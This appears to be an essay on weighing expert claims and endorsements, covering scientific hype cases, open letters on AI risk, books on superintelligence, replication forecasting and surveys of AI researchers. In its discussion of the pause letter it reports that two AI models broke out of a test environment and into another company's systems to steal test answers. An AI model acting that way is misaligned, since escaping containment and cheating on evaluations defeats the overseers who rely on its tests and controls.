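At a University of Utah press conference on 23 March 1989, the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion at room temperature by passing a current through heavy water. Fleischmann was a Fellow of the Royal Society, and the news spread worldwide before most physicists could read a paper. The chemists' main evidence was heat that they couldn't explain by chemistry, but ordinary fusion producing that much heat would have released enough neutrons to kill anyone nearby.

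Several laboratories soon announced supporting results. Georgia Tech withdrew its own within days, after discovering that its neutron detector responded to heat. Laboratories that saw an effect could announce it at once, while those that saw nothing had to check that they had done the experiment properly before reporting it. The early reports therefore made the claim look stronger than it was. By the start of May, teams at Caltech and elsewhere had reported that they couldn't find the effect.

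LK-99 had no prestigious backing. In July 2023 a little-known South Korean group posted preprints about a lead-based material they said conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and normal pressure. Videos of a fragment partly floating above a magnet spread on social media, and laboratories and hobbyists rushed to make the material. Within about four weeks, researchers had traced its sudden drop in resistance to an impurity, copper sulphide, and a German team had grown pure crystals and found that they were insulators.

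In 2023, a claim of room-temperature superconductivity in *Nature* misled people for longer than a similar claim in the viral LK-99 preprint, mainly because the preprint's recipe was public and its ingredients were cheap. In March, *Nature* published the paper from Ranga Dias's group at the University of Rochester, although it had retracted an earlier superconductivity paper from the group six months before. It retracted the new one in November.

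Theranos lasted much longer because outsiders couldn't test its product. The company said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. Magazines put its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, on their covers, and investors valued it at about $9 billion. Its directors included two former US secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, who were eminent in diplomacy but had no special ability to judge a blood test.

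In February 2015 John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, pointed out in the medical journal *JAMA* that Theranos had published almost nothing in the scientific literature. That October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company ran most of its tests on conventional machines, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. A reader in 2014 could have noticed the missing data without knowing any chemistry, though the company's famous directors may have made it easier to overlook.

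The fourth claim is still in dispute. Microsoft wants to build a quantum computer from topological qubits, which should resist errors because they spread information across a device instead of storing it in one place. In 2018 *Nature* published a paper by a Delft group, led by a Microsoft employee, that reported strong evidence for the exotic states such qubits need. Two other physicists, Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, obtained more of the data and found that the published part was misleading. The group retracted the paper in 2021 and apologised for insufficient scientific rigour.

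In February 2025 Microsoft said it had built a chip with the world's first topological qubits. The same day, *Nature* published a paper in which Microsoft researchers described a way to read out the state of a device. They wrote that the measurements couldn't by themselves show whether that state was topological. *Nature* also released the reviewers' reports, with an editorial note that the results were not evidence for topological states. The journal had endorsed a measuring technique, not the new kind of qubit reported in the headlines.

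Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, argued in 2025 that the test Microsoft uses to recognise topological devices can give different answers depending on the range of data it covers. Microsoft rejected this. In June 2026 *Nature* published a critique of Microsoft's 2025 paper together with the company's reply, so both sides can now cite the same journal. A lay reader's most useful check is to compare the company's announcement with the paper's description of what was measured.

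### Prestigious dismissals

Prestigious sources have also dismissed ideas that worked. In an editorial on 13 January 1920, the *New York Times* mocked the physicist Robert Goddard for thinking that a rocket could work in space, where it would have nothing to push against. The newspaper wrote that he seemed to lack "the knowledge ladled out daily in high schools". But a rocket moves by throwing gas backwards and needs nothing to push against. Goddard had already fired small rockets in a vacuum chamber and reported the results in a paper that the Smithsonian Institution published. The newspaper printed a correction in July 1969, while Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

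In October 1903, about ten weeks before the Wright brothers flew, The New York Times suggested that a flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop.

Specialists have made similar mistakes. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, called the idea of getting useful power from atoms "moonshine". The first nuclear reactor started up nine years later. In 2005 *Nature* rejected a paper by Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman on how to stop the immune system from reacting to synthetic RNA. It appeared instead in *Immunity*, a more specialised journal. The work later made the main Covid vaccines possible and won a Nobel prize.

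Stories about wrongly dismissed ideas are as selective as stories about failed hype. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines because it had received so many. It was right, but few people tell that story. Without a count of all the ideas that experts have dismissed, readers can't use the famous mistakes to judge how much a dismissal should lower their confidence. The mistakes are still a reason not to lower it to zero, especially when the critic, like the *Times* in 1920, hasn't addressed a published experiment.

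A general suspicion of hype can go wrong in the same way. "What's Behind Technological Hype?", Funk's 2019 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, makes a good case against nanotechnology. In 2001 the US National Science Foundation forecast a market of $1 trillion by 2015, but sales of the most-hyped materials, graphene and carbon nanotubes, were still below $5 billion. The forecast covered much more than those two materials, so the comparison exaggerates the forecast's error.

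Funk is just as sceptical about electric cars and AI. He cites Tesla's losses and years of pessimistic articles in *Nature*, but by 2024 about a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric. He also cites DeepMind's loss of about $580 million in 2017. In 2020, the year after his article appeared, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest for predicting protein structures. Funk was writing mainly about profits and productivity, so a scientific success doesn't refute him, but these companies' early losses turned out to be poor evidence about what their technology could do.

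### Right about the direction, wrong about the date

In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported on the perceptron, a simple neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt with money from the US Navy. In a demonstration, a computer learned to tell left from right after 50 attempts. The Navy expected later versions to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce themselves and be conscious. The report added that they would recognise people and instantly translate speech.

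Computers can now do both of those last two things, using much larger neural networks, but it took more than half a century from the 1958 article to get there. In the meantime, opinion swung too far the other way. In 1969 two eminent AI researchers, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, proved that simple perceptrons can't solve certain basic problems. The proofs were correct, but many researchers took them as a reason to give up on neural networks. Anyone who accepted that pessimism would have missed where the field was going.

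This fits Fye and colleagues' finding that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when. But the perceptron is a favorable example. Enthusiasts have also promised fusion power since the 1950s, and no fusion plant supplies electricity yet. When an early predicted date passes without result, that is weak evidence against the idea, but it is not evidence that the idea will eventually work.

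### Do AI warnings resemble past panics?

Hype can also take the form of fear. In *Existential Risk?* (2023), a letter responding to the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng endorses the investor Marc Andreessen's argument that every new technology sets off a predictable moral panic. The examples come from Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper stories, and include fears that elevators caused brain fever, that recorded sound harmed babies and that cars would destroy the world. Ng thinks current fears about AI feel similar, though he notes that they are more intense and that prominent scientists share them.

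One objection is that people remember these panics because they were silly. A different selection could include warnings that proved correct, such as those from public health scientists in the 1920s that leaded petrol would poison people, and from chemists in 1974 that spray-can gases would damage the ozone layer. Even the cars on Ng's list are a mixed example, since road crashes now kill more than a million people a year.

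Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) checked a list of this kind, made up of 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms about health or the environment, and judged that only four really were. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists hadn't settled the question. A list of supposed false alarms therefore needs checking before anyone uses it as evidence. The study doesn't show that most alarms are justified, though, because the 88 cases aren't a random sample of warnings and the three researchers are sympathetic to precaution.

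If every new technology sets off a panic, then panic is equally likely whether a technology is dangerous or harmless, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Public alarm about AI should then leave a reader's estimate of the danger unchanged. To justify lowering that estimate, Ng would need to show that most new technologies turn out to be harmless, which is a claim about the prior, and that AI resembles them in the ways that matter.

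No society can look back on a correct warning that everyone would die, so the lack of such cases in the historical record is weaker evidence against extinction warnings than a similar lack would be against warnings of smaller disasters.

Ng notes that AI warnings, unlike the elevator scare, have the backing of prominent scientists, but specialists raise false alarms too. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade, and famines on that scale didn't happen. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined genes from different species, and the dangers they feared never appeared. To find out how often such warnings are right, researchers would have to collect every warning that scientists published in some past period, without knowing how each one turned out, and then check them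 all.

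## Open letters and books on AI risk

Since 2023, scientists and AI company executives have published many of their warnings about AI as open letters, and critics have replied with a letter of their own. A long list of signatures is weaker evidence for a letter's claims than it looks, because people sign for different reasons and each letter mixes facts, forecasts and advice.

### Five letters

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI companies to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. TIME reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind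 and Anthropic signed it. In July, BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, published a reply that opens "AI is not an existential threat to humanity".

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, or AI vastly more capable than humans, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg covered the launch in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The following summer, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Two nonprofits backed the employees, according to Reuters.

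| Letter | Date | Organiser | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | 31,810 |
| Statement on AI Risk | 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Hundreds at release |
| Reply to "AI doom" | 18 July 2023 | BCS | More than 1,370 |
| Statement on Superintelligence | 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | 134,015 |
| Pacing the Frontier | 28 July 2026 | AI company employees | 1,134 at launch, later 1,324 |

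The lists of signatories overlap. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, signed the pause letter, the Statement on AI Risk and the superintelligence statement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the Statement on AI Risk and *Pacing the Frontier*. Adding the lists together would count some people two or three times. The number of independent endorsements is smaller still, because many of the other signatories work together and read the same arguments.

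### Which parts can be judged now

| Letter | Factual claims | Forecasts | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | AI is becoming "human-competitive"; nobody can reliably control it | AI will cause dramatic economic and political disruption | Pause large training runs for six months |
| Statement on AI Risk | AI poses some risk of extinction (implied) | None with a date or probability | Make reducing the risk a global priority |
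| BCS reply | The UK can help lead on standards | AI will be a force for good if we make the right decisions | Set professional and technical standards |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Leading companies are trying to build superintelligence | It could bring great harm, even extinction | Ban it until two conditions are met |
| Pacing the Frontier | AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research; the tools to slow down together don't exist | Progress may outrun human control | Build those tools |

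The pause letter's signatories stated that AI systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks", citing two papers about GPT-4. The model had done well on exams, including a simulated bar exam on which OpenAI reported a score around the top 10%. Paid work is a harder test, and in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects. Two and a half years after the letter, the best agent's work was at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that its newest model scored 41.3% on the same benchmark.

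If "general tasks" means the work people are paid for, the letter's claim that AI was "becoming" human-competitive at them was premature in 2023, though right about the direction. "Becoming" leaves room for both readings. The organisers dropped that word nine days after the letter's date, when the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) described AI as "already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks", which is more than the signatories had agreed to.

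The claim about control has held up better. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the alarm this caused inside AI companies.

The pause letter contains few forecasts. Its most frightening passages are questions, such as whether we should develop minds that might eventually replace us, and signing a question doesn't commit anyone to a prediction. The letter does forecast dramatic disruption, but it gives no date, so the forecast can't yet be proved false. No one can test the letter's recommendation either, because the leading companies didn't pause.

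Humanity's survival since 2023 doesn't help much in choosing between the Statement on AI Risk and the BCS reply. If AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction within a century, spread evenly over the years, the chance of surviving the first three and a half would still be 99.6%. The forecast in the BCS reply is also hard to refute, because if AI turns out badly, the signatories can say that people made the wrong decisions.

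The main factual claim behind the Statement on Superintelligence is easy to check, since several companies say openly that superintelligence is their goal. The publicity for the statement was less careful. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), written for the institute, reports a US poll in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, described this result as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But the other 95% may include people who were unsure or wanted only mild rules.

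*Pacing the Frontier* is unusual because its central factual claim is about what AI companies believe, and its signatories work at those companies. Their signatures are first-hand testimony for that claim. Anthropic had also argued in research published in June that its models were already writing most of the code added to its codebase. The signatures are weaker evidence about whether progress will outrun human control, because that is a forecast.

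### What a signature shows

For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought a pause was unrealistic or the wrong step. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and an anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

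Most of them didn't share the letter's apocalyptic worries either. A few put extinction first, including James Koppel, who thinks that even a 1% chance of it is reason enough not to build more powerful systems. Many more talked about misinformation, job losses, fraud, or the concentration of power in a few companies. They all agreed that companies were developing AI too fast. Some hoped the letter would give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, and others wanted to get the attention of regulators or the public.

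The study was a course paper without peer review, and its sample is small and skewed towards MIT. People with reservations may have been more eager to explain themselves, especially after weeks of public criticism of the letter. So we can't infer from the findings what share of all signatories disagreed with the text, only that someone can sign the letter while rejecting its main request.

Signatories of other letters have behaved similarly. In *Petitions in scientific argumentation*, Hardwicke and Ioannidis (2019) surveyed researchers who had signed a call to stop using the label "statistically significant". Several hadn't read the text before it came out, and many disagreed with some of its points. Most had recently used the practices it condemned.

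A signature on the BCS letter may be weak evidence of what the signer believes about extinction. The sign-up page, BCS's *Sign our open letter on the future of AI*, told people that by signing they agreed the UK could help lead on international standards. Someone who cared mainly about standards could have signed without thinking much about the letter's first sentence.

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* also differ in their reasons, some of which Zvi collects in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). Leo Gao of OpenAI thinks survival depends on a coordinated slowdown. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but wants a plan for one. Another colleague opposes stopping and promises to fight a permanent pause.

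Such a mixed group can sign one text only if the text is mild or vague. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants AI development halted, criticised the letter for this clause by clause. For example, "address emerging risks" could mean fixing today's security problems or stopping machines from replacing humanity. Zvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous on purpose, but thinks a blunter letter would have lost too many signatories. Organisers of any open letter face this trade-off between strong wording and wide support. Readers should therefore assume that signatories agree only with the mildest reasonable reading of what they signed.

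### Who gains from a warning

Some signatories had something to gain. Fortune (2023) listed the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture, among the pause letter's supporters. A pause on models more powerful than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI while its rivals caught up. *A.I. experts downplay 'nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords'* (Taylor, 2023) points out that Elon Musk also signed and had launched his own AI company by July. BCS has an interest in its own letter too, since its chief executive wants licensed professionals to build AI and BCS awards professional qualifications in computing.

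Executives of the leading companies might gain in two other ways. Regulation can cost a small competitor more, relative to its size, than it costs a large company. Warning that a product could be dangerously powerful also advertises its power. But these executives are telling customers, regulators and future juries that their own product might kill people, which companies usually avoid. As in Goldman's example of drug trials, a company-sponsored report is most informative when it goes against the company's interests.

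As an invented example, suppose that 60% of executives who believe the risk is serious would sign a warning, and 30% of those who don't would sign it for commercial reasons. A signature would then double the odds that the executive believes the risk is serious. It would be weaker evidence that the risk is real, because sincere people can be wrong.

The commercial explanation also fits some signatories much better than others. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize, had left Google weeks before the Statement on AI Risk so he could speak freely. Bengio is a university professor. Neither was selling a chatbot, though both may care about their reputations.

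Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which it makes sense for executives to sign a warning about AI and continue to build it, which people often call hypocrisy. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so it can honestly ask for a joint slowdown while racing ahead.

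A joint slowdown could also benefit the leading companies. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI signatory, acknowledged that it would raise antitrust problems. Willison notes that Anthropic hadn't signed another open letter that summer, which supported AI models that anyone can download. Such models compete with Anthropic's own, although the company gives security reasons for its caution about them. *Pacing the Frontier* commits no company to anything, so support for it doesn't show whether the motive is security or commercial advantage.

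The personal risk of signing also matters. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, so their employees risked little by signing it. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Six of them stayed anonymous, according to The Hill. Each of those 13 signatures is probably better evidence of strong conviction than a signature on the 2026 letter.

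Employees can feel pressure to sign a letter that their employer approves of. At Anthropic, where the chief executive and several co-founders signed, 546 names appeared on the first evening, about 10% of the people who listed the company as their employer on LinkedIn. The figure was 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google's AI division. If there was pressure at Anthropic, most people resisted it or never noticed it. The rest didn't necessarily disagree with the letter, since the LinkedIn totals presumably include many people in sales and other jobs far from research, and some employees may not have seen the letter in time.

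### Eminent scientists on both sides

In autumn 2020, two groups of scientists published opposing plans for the Covid pandemic. The Great Barrington Declaration proposed protecting people at high risk and was much more critical of lockdowns than the John Snow Memorandum, which replied that such protection might be impossible and that aiming for herd immunity through infection was unethical. Many people in the media described the Declaration as a fringe view.

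Ioannidis (2022), in *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow*, signatories, compared the people behind the two documents. He counted scientists as top-cited if they were roughly in the top 2% of their field:

| | Great Barrington | John Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures from scientists, November 2021 | 15,019 | 4,200 |
| Original key signatories | 47 | 34 |
| Top-cited key signatories | 21 (45%) | 15 (44%) |
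| Key signatories with over 50,000 Twitter followers, April 2021 | 3 | 10 |

The Great Barrington Declaration has more signatures, the John Snow Memorandum has a larger Twitter presence, and the two tie on citations. A reader who trusted eminent names could have defended either plan. Great Barrington's lead in signatures is uncertain, because its website gave names and affiliations for only 443 of the scientists who signed.

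The part of the paper that drew most criticism was its use of the Kardashian index, which the genomics researcher Neil Hall proposed in 2014:

index = Twitter followers / (43.3 × citations^0.32).

The denominator is the number of followers Hall would have expected from a scientist's citations. It is about 825 for 10,000 citations, so a scientist with that many citations and 100,000 followers would have an index of about 121. Hall jokingly called anyone above 5 a "science Kardashian". The key signatories with the most followers scored between 363 and 2,569, partly because Twitter had grown since 2014 and many people followed scientists during the pandemic. The surgeon David Gorski, who blogs as Orac (2022), complained that the index had always been satire and that the paper's reviewers had missed the joke.

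More importantly, Gelman objects in *The epidemiologists and the Kardashians* that Ioannidis set out to test whether Great Barrington was a minority view among experts, but measured how eminent the signatories were rather than what experts in general thought. If 900 of 1,000 top-cited scientists prefer the John Snow plan, and 15 of them sign its memorandum while 21 of the other 100 sign the Great Barrington declaration, the minority view has more top-cited signatories. Ioannidis himself points out that a majority of the most influential scientists signed neither document.

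Citation counts also did not help predict how soon a vaccine would arrive, which mattered a great deal to the choice. In November 2020, weeks after both documents appeared, researchers reported from the first large trials that vaccines worked, which strengthened the case for delaying infections.

Ioannidis had already argued against using petitions to settle scientific questions in *Scientific petitions and open letters in the covid-19 era* (2020). Majorities of scientists have been wrong before, he writes, and the experts who sign may lack some of the expertise a question requires. A petition of a few paragraphs has no room to explain uncertainty. Junior researchers may feel they have to sign what their superiors support, and signatories hardly ever disclose conflicts of interest, as they would in a journal. He does not object to petitions about ethics or injustice.

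### What a letter can correct

All this counts against using signatures as evidence that AI will or won't cause a catastrophe, but letters can correct mistaken beliefs about what experts think. In May 2023, Hinton, Bengio and three leading AI executives signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Whatever their motives, and whether or not they were right, their signatures showed that people other than cranks and science fiction fans worried about this risk, which someone could easily have doubted before.

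The Center for AI Safety said that one of its aims was to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, so that everyone would know this and know that others knew it. A researcher and all their colleagues may worry in private but say nothing for fear of looking foolish. A public list of concerned experts ends this silence even if it contains no new argument.

The BCS letter likewise refutes the opposite claim, that everyone who understands AI expects disaster. The citation data in Ioannidis's paper refute the idea that no eminent scientist supported the Great Barrington Declaration. But none of these lists can show which view is more common, which would require representative surveys of AI researchers.

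Signing a letter can also be a political act that changes what happens next. Zvi became more hopeful about the future after *Pacing the Frontier*, partly because he expected it to have an effect and partly because he hadn't known that so many employees would sign. Only the second reason treats the signatures as evidence, and they are evidence of how people inside AI companies feel.

### What publishers check

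Letters and books on AI risk often support each other. The pause letter cites 12 works, including four books, for its claim that AI poses profound risks. Tegmark, whose institute organised the letter, wrote one of the books, and Stuart Russell, whom the institute consulted on the text, wrote another. The first work cited is a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, who publicly rejected the letter because they thought it distracted from harms AI was already causing.

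Oxford University Press published another of the four, *Superintelligence* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 2014. Bostrom argues that a machine much more intelligent than people could become impossible to control, and that its goals could be disastrous for us even if nobody intended harm. A university press normally sends a proposal or manuscript to outside academics, and a board of academics then decides whether to approve it. The outside academics can judge whether an argument is coherent and whether the author knows the relevant research. Presses don't usually publish these academics' reports, so the public can't see which parts they examined.

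Media attention also can't verify forecasts. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that if programs kept improving at their recent rate, they might beat the human world champion at Go in about a decade. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, less than two years after the book came out. Most specialists were surprised too, so this doesn't reflect badly on the press. Bostrom warns in the preface, "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong."

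Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 with Little, Brown, a trade publisher. They argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods will kill everyone, and they want an international ban. A trade editor tries to make a book clear and likely to sell, and a lawyer may read it for libel, but fact-checking is mostly up to the author, as the faulty quotations in Rosenbaum's book showed. Publication by Little, Brown is therefore almost no evidence for or against the argument. Oxford's approval of Bostrom's book is some evidence that his reasoning is competent, but hardly any that his conclusions are true.

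The second book isn't independent support for the first, either. Bostrom drew on Yudkowsky's earlier work, so a mistake in that work could appear in both.

### What the reviewers said

Praise on a book's cover has the same weakness as an open letter, because publishers ask for it and print only the favourable replies. The physicist Tegmark, the actor Stephen Fry and the nuclear policy expert Jon Wolfsthal praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and all three supported the Statement on Superintelligence a month later. Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, also recommended the book, but his expertise is in economics. The security specialist Bruce Schneier wrote that both sceptics and believers needed to understand its arguments, so he recommended the book without judging its conclusion.

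Independent reviews are more useful because reviewers identify the steps in an argument that might be wrong. Russell found Bostrom's case persuasive. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, reviewing *Superintelligence* in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015, questioned the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep growing and bring almost unlimited power. He also thought that giving a machine acceptable ethics would be easier than Bostrom supposed.

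Critics of the later book focused on how quickly AI will improve. If progress is gradual, people can learn from mistakes that aren't fatal. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, argued that the book's case depends on AI becoming vastly more capable very quickly, and that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend this assumption. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar complaint and added that they treat alignment as all or nothing, when a system with slightly wrong goals might still be safe enough to help fix the next one.

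Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradual progress doesn't solve the problem, because at some point people will have to rely on their safety methods for the first time with a system that could overpower them, and they won't get a second try if the methods fail. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist who signed the pause letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that he worried about having only one shot.

Yudkowsky and MacAskill disagree partly about whether safety methods that work on one generation of AI will keep working on the next. Researchers can test this each time a more capable model appears, although no test on a weaker system can fully show how a stronger one will behave. Readers deciding between the two views will learn more from those test results than from either writer's reputation.

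## Have experts' judgements been accurate?

Goldman thought track records were the best guide to which experts to trust, but people who endorse claims rarely have one. A reviewer who accepts a paper doesn't state how likely its main result is to be right, and nobody checks later. A few groups of experts have put probabilities on claims that others later settled, so researchers can count how often those experts were right.

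### Betting on replications

Some SCORE teams repeated studies, about half of which replicated. Meanwhile, two other teams asked people to predict the results for claims from 3,000 social science papers.

One of them, Replication Markets, ran a market with play money. Suppose a share in a claim pays 100 points if the claim replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the claim has a 70% chance of replicating should buy below 70 points and sell above that. The price therefore comes to reflect what traders think, and the organisers read it as the probability that the claim will replicate. They expected 500 forecasters and offered over $100,000 in real prizes to the most accurate, according to *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019).

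The other team, repliCATS, used small discussion groups. The University of Melbourne's *repliCATS* page calls the method "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Members study the claim and form their own view, compare reasons with the group, and then give estimates, which the organisers combine mathematically. Members don't have to agree, which makes it harder for a cascade to start.

Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, checked both methods against 37 replications:

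| | Prediction markets | Discussion groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes predicted correctly (median) | 73% | 68% |
| Lowest and highest figures | 68% to 76% | 59% to 78% |
| Chance of rating a claim that replicated above one that failed (median) | 76% | 76% |

The Center for Open Science announced only the best figure for each method, 76% and 78%. Choosing the best measure after seeing the results makes a method look more accurate than it is, so the medians are safer to rely on.

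If half of the claims replicate, tossing a coin or always predicting success will be right about 50% of the time. Both forecasting methods did better than that, but 37 claims is a small sample. The markets predicted 27 correctly (73%), and their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 85%. The difference between 76% and 78% is a single claim. The New York Times (2026) reports 132 replications, which would make the estimates more precise, but the paper's abstract gives 37.

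The markets did not clearly outperform the discussion groups, which suggests that betting was not the main thing that made judgements accurate. However, a sample this small could easily hide a modest advantage for the markets.

A forecast that is right 73% of the time, for both good and bad claims, has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, so a favourable one would raise a reader's confidence in a claim from 50% to 73%. Learning that an economics estimate came from a top journal rather than a respected lower-ranked one would hardly change the reader's confidence.

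### What the paper shows and the journal's name doesn't

A journal's name can't help a reader tell a study of 2,000 people from a study of 40 in the same issue. Someone who reads both papers can compare their sample sizes and the strength of their statistical evidence, and judge whether each hypothesis was plausible to begin with.

Some predictions about which findings will replicate take little expertise. Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) compares prediction markets with the simple rule that a finding will replicate if its p-value is below 0.005. If there were no real effect, a result at least that extreme would turn up in fewer than 1 in 200 studies. The usual threshold is 1 in 20. The rule did nearly as well as the markets, though both were often wrong.

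Forecasters can also predict which preprints will reach prestigious journals. Gordon, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the publication and citation outcomes of COVID-19 preprints*, asked 49 people, most of them recruited from SCORE, about 400 widely discussed preprints. Among the preprints that journals published after the survey, about 15% of the fifth that forecasters thought least likely to reach a high-impact journal did so, compared with over 60% of the fifth they thought most likely. Part of the information in a journal's acceptance is therefore already available from the preprint. The forecasters also estimated whether later studies would agree with each preprint, but Gordon and colleagues didn't check those answers, so we can't tell from this study whether the forecasters were recognising sound work or only the kind of work that famous journals publish.

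Forecasters may be too trusting of published research. In *Using Prediction Markets and Forecasting Surveys* (Dreber, 2026), 16 of 28 studies (57%) replicated, whereas market prices implied that 70% would and a survey of forecasters implied 65%. With only 28 studies, chance could explain these gaps. Prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.43, which is useful but far from perfect. Dreber concludes that we learn much more from repeating a study than from predicting its result.

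### Machines as forecasters

Three other SCORE teams built automated systems, one of which filled a prediction market with trading bots. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems agreed modestly with human judgements but failed to separate claims that replicated from claims that didn't. This is another reason to be cautious about the psychology study that used a machine-learning model to link press coverage with weak findings.

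Newer systems have done better. In 2025 the Center for Open Science started a public competition and scored entries with the Brier score, the average of

(probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the claim replicated and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* gives these figures:

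| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate of top-rated fifth minus bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 32 points |

These results use each team's best model, chosen after the outcomes were known, so a user who had to pick a model in advance would probably do worse. The third round also moved to a new field, health behaviour, where fewer claims replicated than the teams had come to expect. A model's score may now be a reasonable second opinion on a psychology paper, but nobody has shown that it works for a paper about AI.

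### Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers have mostly recorded their forecasts in surveys, which don't reward accuracy. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. The team invited everyone it could reach and offered $50 for taking part. The response rate was 15%, or 2,778 people.

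The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The mean was 9%, while 42% of respondents gave less than 5% and 38% gave at least 10%. Grace and colleagues also asked more directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, using three wordings. The median was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%.

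The survey's response rate was 15%, so its results could be skewed if worried researchers were keener to answer. The *FAQ* by AI Impacts, which organised the survey, points out that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were less likely to respond, but those who did gave similar answers to everyone else. These checks make it more likely that the survey shows what AI researchers believed, but they don't test whether those beliefs were right.

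Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking people to estimate the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens our existence.

Wording affected the answers about timing. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when there would be a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at every task, and the combined answer was in 17 years. They asked others how likely this was within 10, 20 and 40 years, and those answers implied a 50% chance in 34 years. The type of milestone mattered even more. Respondents gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at all tasks by 2047, but at all occupations only by 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together, and averaging thousands of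 answers can't remove an error that the question causes in all of them.

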